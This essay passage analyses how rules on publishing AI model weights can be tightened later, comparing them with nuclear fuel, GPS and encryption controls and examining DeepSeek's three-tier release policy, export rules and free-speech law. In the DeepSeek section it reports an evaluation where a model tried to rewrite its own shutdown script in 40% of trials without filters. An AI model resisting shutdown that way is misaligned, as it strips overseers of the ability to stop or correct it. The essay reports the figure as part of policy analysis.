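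By the early 2020s, governments had converted more than 100 reactors and isotope plants or confirmed their shutdown. They had removed or disposed of over seven tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, including material from Russia and other suppliers, and had removed all highly enriched uranium from 33 countries and Taiwan.

Officials still missed most of their deadlines. In 2004 they hoped to return all fresh fuel of Russian origin by the end of 2005, but the last highly enriched uranium did not leave Ukraine until 2012. In 2009 the United States expected to finish converting reactors by about 2018. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the work in 2016. By then the expected date was 2035, and 74 civilian reactors still used highly enriched fuel or planned to. Many were in Russia, which had mostly stopped cooperating.

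### Stopping supply is easier than recovery

The United States could stop exporting highly enriched uranium much faster than it could recover the fuel it had already exported. Since 1992, American law has mostly limited exports to operators who agree to convert to low-enriched fuel when a suitable one becomes available, but the law binds only American suppliers. In 1975, weeks before the fall of Saigon, American technicians removed the fuel from a reactor the United States had helped build in Dalat, South Vietnam. The removal succeeded, but the Soviet Union then refuelled the reactor with uranium enriched to 36%, and the last of that fuel did not leave Vietnam until 2013.

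Recovery was possible because officials had records of how much uranium they had shipped and to whom, and inspectors could weigh what was left. Operators also got something in exchange, usually new fuel and someone to take away the old, and they could continue their experiments. Even so, the work took decades, and it could not recover what foreign scientists had learned from running the reactors.

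Nobody has a record of who has copies of PGP. A government could have offered users a weaker replacement, but it would not have known whom to contact, and users who accepted could have kept a copy of the original.

### Fuel, a signal or a program

A government can stop its own companies from supplying nuclear fuel or new AI models. A fuel embargo slowly disables a reactor because the reactor uses up its fuel, but a model that has already been downloaded keeps working after the supply of new ones stops.

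A given AI ability needs less hardware each year, whereas the amount of uranium in a bomb has barely changed since the 1950s. This weakens the argument that a government can track the chips large models need much as it tracked uranium.

GPS is a better comparison for a hosted model such as Fable than for published weights, because the owner of a hosted model can still degrade it or turn it off. The history of GPS shows that users may not trust a promise to leave such power unused. Civilians worried for years about a feature the government said it would never use again, and officials concluded that only removing it would end the worry. A developer that says it has no plans to retire a hosted model is asking its customers to trust a similar assurance.

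Published code is the closest match for released weights. People copied PGP across borders within days, the authorities could threaten only its author, and no later change in the rules affected the copies. The best objection to this comparison is that weights are much harder to recreate. A competent programmer could read Snuffle's four pages and write a new version from memory, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers per page, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them about how to build another model.

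Encryption controls failed partly because the mathematics was public and foreign programmers could write equally strong products. Limits on future AI releases might hold for longer, because only a few organisations can train a leading model, but the governments responsible for those organisations would have to agree on the limits. If one of the organisations published its weights, others could copy within hours a model they could not have trained themselves.

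## Release rules that can be tightened later

The wording of a release rule affects how easily a government or developer can change it for the next model. A rule that compares each new model with those already public loosens with every strong release, even if nobody intends it to. A fixed limit instead covers more models as they improve, until somebody raises it.

### An export rule that outsiders could loosen

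In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the first US export rule to cover model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of such a model to most customers outside a group of close allies. The rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

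The exemption for weaker closed models made some sense, because a foreign buyer who couldn't get one could download something better for free. It probably exempted few models at first, or none, because Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, well below the threshold. But a Chinese laboratory could later have exempted American companies' weaker closed models from the US export rule by publishing a good enough model, and the Commerce Department would have had no say.

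This was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Most of the complaints had been about the rule's limits on chip sales, but the withdrawal also covered its provisions on weights. It caused little disruption because companies had not yet organised their releases around the rule.

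Some companies make similar comparisons in their own policies. One safety framework from August 2025, posted by METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, requires the company to protect unreleased weights with measures such as encryption. This applies only to models "not inferior" to at least one open-weight model on the market, presumably because there is little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The comparison is unclear because the framework doesn't specify which open-weight model to use. Read literally, "at least one" could mean the weakest one ever published, and the requirement would then cover nearly every model.

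### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of how it will decide which weights to publish. The company restated its commitment to open weights but for the first time described when it would keep a model closed.

DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer each model through its website and programming interface and whether to publish the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for the first kind of release is not automatically approved for the second.

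DeepSeek's staff assess four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each, they ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). The answers may differ between DeepSeek's website and a downloaded copy of the same model, because the website's filters run on the company's servers and don't come with the weights. DeepSeek therefore has to test every candidate for open release with those filters off.

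The filters can make a large difference. In November, Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek commissioned. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them. Even with the filters off, tests cover only the model as DeepSeek made it. To learn what a criminal could turn it into, testers would also have to fine-tune it for malicious tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

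After the tests, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest one that anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | An ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards, tests with filters off, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
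| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek's red lines, the levels of danger it will not accept, draw on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework takes account of where people use a model, who might misuse it and which abilities would help them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company sets the tier separately for each area, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking could still be L3 in biology.

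At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that keep working after release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the teams they come from, which include management, product and operations as well as safety and law. The committee can choose whether to invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the staff who evaluate models separate from the staff who release them, which should help if the evaluators' findings reach the committee unedited.

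DeepSeek relies on its experts' judgement instead of numerical limits, and it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margins. The committee can therefore become stricter or more lenient without rewriting anything. If it became more lenient, outsiders could find out only from the model card, a public description that DeepSeek issues with each model, which must summarise the test results and give reasons for the release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

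The summary may not have stayed up for long. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the summary was gone from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, and relied on copies other people had saved. The article gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may only have wanted to correct something, so it is too early to conclude that the company has abandoned the policy.

### A model at 78 and a model at 77

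Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 90. DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 78. It falls in L2, so the company does the extra analysis, the committee approves the release, and DeepSeek publishes the weights. DeepSeek's next model scores 77. It would have been L2 a month earlier, but the best open-weight model now scores 78, so the new model is L1 and needs only an ordinary assessment.

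If DeepSeek had finished the two models in the opposite order, both would have been L2. The number of reviews depends on which model it finishes first, so the rule creates a small case of path dependence.

Now compare a fixed ceiling, under which every model that scores 75 or more needs the extra review.

| Model's score | Best open model at the time | DeepSeek's tiers | Fixed ceiling of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
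| 78 | 70 | Extra review | Extra review |
| 77 | 78 | Ordinary assessment | Extra review |
| 74, if it comes first | 70 | Extra review | Ordinary assessment |
| 74, if it comes last | 78 | Ordinary assessment | Ordinary assessment |

The moving baseline starts out stricter than the fixed ceiling, because it catches the model at 74 if that model comes first. It becomes more lenient once the model at 78 is public. The order of release makes no difference under the fixed ceiling.

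The threshold for the top tier also moves. A model that scores 92 is L3 today, but it will become L2 if a closed model reaches 95 next month. The highest closed score could fall if a provider withdrew its best model, but the highest open score can only rise.

Other companies' releases count as well. If DeepSeek's next model is slightly worse at hacking than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, it will be L1 for cyberattacks, even though K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests. By publishing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced how much review DeepSeek must do under its own policy.

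A fixed ceiling, by contrast, can become too strict as models improve. If open models all score above 100 in two years, a ceiling of 75 will send almost every new one to review, including many that nobody considers dangerous any more. Officials would have to keep raising it. If they are too busy or divided to act, a fixed ceiling will hold more models back, while a moving baseline will let more through. A government choosing between the two is therefore partly choosing which of these outcomes it prefers when it fails to act.

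### Whether the moving baseline does harm

Supporters of a moving baseline can answer that withholding a model prevents very little harm when people already have a comparable one. If criminals can download the model that scores 78, they have no obvious use for the one that scores 77. Suppose the first model does 50 units of harm a year, and releasing the second would raise that to 51 while adding 5 units of benefit. A ceiling that blocked the second model would prevent 1 unit of harm but give up 5 units of benefit.

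This seems right for two similar models. But models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to a criminal. If the first needs a rack of expensive chips and the second needs only a gaming computer, far more people could run the second in private, yet a comparison of abilities alone would put it in the lowest tier.

Reviewers of the first model should also account for the later models that its release will exempt from extra review. Suppose they expect the first model to bring 30 units of benefit and 24 of harm, and approve it. Four later models with scores between 70 and 78 then skip the extra review. If each has a one-in-ten chance of a danger that its score doesn't show, and each dangerous model does 40 units of harm that the review would have prevented, the exemption adds 4 × 0.1 × 40 = 16 units of expected harm. The total expected harm is then 40 units, and the release was a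 mistake unless skipping four reviews saves more than 10 units. The reviewers could avoid this by releasing the first model and still reviewing the later ones.

DeepSeek has left itself some room to do this. 程 reports that for each danger, staff must record how much the model adds on its own and how much it adds to a cumulative total. Anyone who took the cumulative figure seriously would notice a series of small increases. But the tier still depends on the comparison with models already published, and DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. Suppose the red line is at 85 and a less careful company publishes a model that scores 88. A DeepSeek model that scores 86 would be over the line but in the lowest tier. DeepSeek could still stop it under its general rule against unacceptable risk, if the ordinary assessment caught the problem.

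DeepSeek could fix this by doing the red-line analysis for every model above a set score, whatever else is public. It could also update the open baseline only once a year. If it kept the baseline at 70 until January, the models scoring 78 and 77 would both get a full review. Neither change would recall models already released, but companies could no longer immediately use one bad release to justify the next. A careful drafter would also decide whether stolen weights count as public. If they do, a thief can lower the standard for everyone, as the person who leaked LLaMA might have done.

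Unexpected changes in a moving baseline mostly help developers, since a rival's release can move their unfinished model down a tier but never up. A yearly baseline, though, gives them a fixed number to plan around, which investors may value more than an occasional lucky exemption.

### Hosting first and releasing in stages

A government could require developers to host a model for a fixed period, say 60 days, before publishing the weights. The developers could then watch how people used the model while they were still able to shut it off. DeepSeek could wait voluntarily, since it approves hosting and weight releases separately.

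Hosting a model before releasing its weights is a better way to find accidents and unexpected abilities than to find determined misuse. Most people use a hosted model with its filters on, and a criminal who plans to use the weights has good reason to wait for their release.

The delay also hurts developers more in a fast market. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was 64 days behind the best closed ones. Waiting another 60 days would have made the gap 124 days. A startup with few chips would suffer most, because it would have to serve its new model to the whole world during the weeks when interest was highest.

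Developers would know the earliest date they could publish, but not whether officials would let them. Allowing the release automatically on day 60 unless officials objected in writing would remove much of that doubt. But officials would then have to act to stop a release, and an agency with too few staff would end up approving everything.

Özcan and colleagues propose access tiers in which developers give a risky model's weights to vetted researchers first. A developer can close a tier to new members at any time but cannot retrieve the copies it has handed out, and Meta's LLaMA leaked while in a programme of this kind. If each laboratory has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, a programme with 20 laboratories has about a 10% chance of at least one leak that year, and a programme with 200 has about a 63% chance. Early stages should therefore be small, or researchers should work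 on the developer's computers without taking a copy away.

Under a tiered system, a developer can be fairly sure of some kind of release, but it may not know which kind until the tests are finished. This uncertainty matters little to a university but a great deal to a startup that has told investors its model will be free to download.

### Review dates and expiry dates

A government can also write a review date into a rule. Officials then have to reconsider the rule even if they dislike reopening settled questions, and the companies concerned know when to expect the review. President Clinton's 1996 directive set a review date for the deliberate error in GPS.

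If nobody reaches a decision, a rule with a review date stays in place, while a rule with an expiry date ends. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse without having to vote for repeal. A temporary limit on open weights could end the same way once attention to the incident that prompted it had faded. But if a permission to publish weights expired because officials could not agree to renew it, developers would have to stop publishing, however harmless their models were.

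Frequent reviews make planning harder for developers. Suppose a government reviews its rules every January, and a model takes six months from the start of training to release. If developers start training at times spread evenly across the year, half their models will come out after a review whose outcome they could not have known when they began. With a review every two years, that share falls to a quarter.

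The government could promise to hold each model to the rules in force when its training began. Stricter rules would then take six months to have full effect. Open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about six months, so even a restriction adopted as soon as officials saw a dangerous closed model might take effect barely in time, or too late. Developers could also rush to start training before a review. It might be better to keep the promise for ordinary models and warn developers from the start that the most capable ones will be held to the rules in force at release.

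### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from legal claims if the company takes certain steps. Under a 1998 American law, for example, a website is generally not liable for pirated material its users upload if it promptly removes the material after the copyright owner complains.

A safe harbour for open weights could protect developers who tested their models with filters off, tried malicious fine-tuning and published the results. Some opponents of California's SB 1047 could not see how an open release would ever count as reasonable care, and a list of steps like this would have addressed their objection. A safe harbour would probably give developers more certainty than the other designs.

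Part of that certainty comes from taking away victims' right to sue a developer that has done everything on the list. The certainty also makes the rule harder to tighten. American websites have built their businesses around the 1998 law, and Congress has not changed its main terms in more than 25 years, despite steady complaints from film studios and record companies.

A legislature could keep more freedom by putting the protection in the statute and letting an agency update the list of tests every year. A developer that met this year's list would stay protected for this year's model, though it would not know what next year's list required. Since nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are released, punishing developers later for following the rules at the time would do little except discourage them from publishing.

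### Contracts that let users leave

Governments can make future restrictions less disruptive by helping users prepare for them. For example, a ministry that buys an AI system could require the contractor to hand over the tuning examples and test questions, use a common request format, and demonstrate once a year that the system works with a second model.

There are precedents for rules against vendor lock-in. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch providers, normally within 30 days after a notice period of at most two months. Providers may not charge for switching after January 2027. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against dependence on one vendor through contract terms on matters such as moving data and models.

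These terms can save a lot of money. If the hospital described earlier switched contractors and the old one kept the tuning examples, it would have to spend $300,000 on new ones. If it had a one-in-ten chance of being forced to switch during the contract, the right to keep the examples would be worth $30,000 on average. Storing ten thousand letters costs almost nothing, although the contractor might charge more because the hospital could leave.

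This design creates no legal uncertainty for developers of open models, because they can publish what they like. They do lose some confidence that today's users will stay for the next version, which is a real drawback for a country that hopes to make its models the world's standard. The design only helps users move between models, and would do little for a hospital that needs open weights if developers stopped publishing them.

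### Where export controls can still act

US export rules mostly do not apply to published technology or software, and posting a file for anyone to download counts as publishing. A developer can therefore remove its weights from export controls by releasing them, unless another rule prevents the release.

The Commerce Department could write such a rule, as the government did in the 1990s when it treated posting encryption software online as an export. The 2018 law behind today's export controls exempts them from the usual public comment period and from most ordinary court challenges, so the department could issue the rule quickly and a later administration could undo it just as quickly.

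Export controls can work after a model is published, at the kind of chokepoint Khawam described, only if they target something that is still scarce or private. The government can limit sales of the chips that run the largest models, and it can control unpublished training methods and the weights of later versions. It already forbids Americans to help certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even when nothing they provide would itself need a licence. An American engineer who tuned a public model for such a programme or service could break the law without exporting any weights.

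Governments could also impose controls through cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would make it harder to rent a data centre anonymously. Such a rule would not cover foreign cloud companies unless the US government made compliance a condition of selling them chips.

These measures work best against armies and large companies, which need a lot of hardware and expert help, and much less well against a fraudster running a small model on a home computer.

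Export rules also do not stop weights from entering the United States. To restrict Chinese models, the US government might try to use its power over communications technology from foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department used that power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the power rests largely on the same sanctions law that exempts "informational materials", so a ban on downloading weights would probably be challenged under the exemption that helped TikTok in 2020.

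### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. No American court seems to have decided whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech under the amendment.

The closest cases concern computer code. After the withdrawn ruling in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order was easier to justify because it was directed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

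Someone seeking speech protection for weights could argue that researchers publish them to share results and that other scientists study them to learn how models work. The government could reply that nobody reads trillions of numbers for the ideas in them, and that the developer chose none of them individually. Both descriptions are accurate, so a court might reasonably follow *Corley* and accept that publication is partly speech while letting the government restrict what the file can do.

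The government would then have to show that its rule served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In such cases the Supreme Court has also asked for evidence that a rule will reduce real harm "in a direct and material way". A fixed ceiling would therefore be hardest to defend when officials used it to block a model weaker than one already on Hugging Face. A moving baseline has faults as a safety rule, but it would avoid that problem.

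Courts can defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and largely accepted the government's account of the danger. A government with good evidence about a particular model might receive similar deference.

A licensing system faces a further test because it stops people before they publish. Since a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court has expected officials who license speech to decide quickly and to let a judge review a refusal promptly. The encryption rules that Bernstein challenged met neither requirement and left officials a great deal of discretion. Such discretion lets an agency tighten a rule at short notice, but it could also lead an American court to strike the rule down. An agency that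 wants the power to last would do better to publish its criteria and set itself a short deadline.
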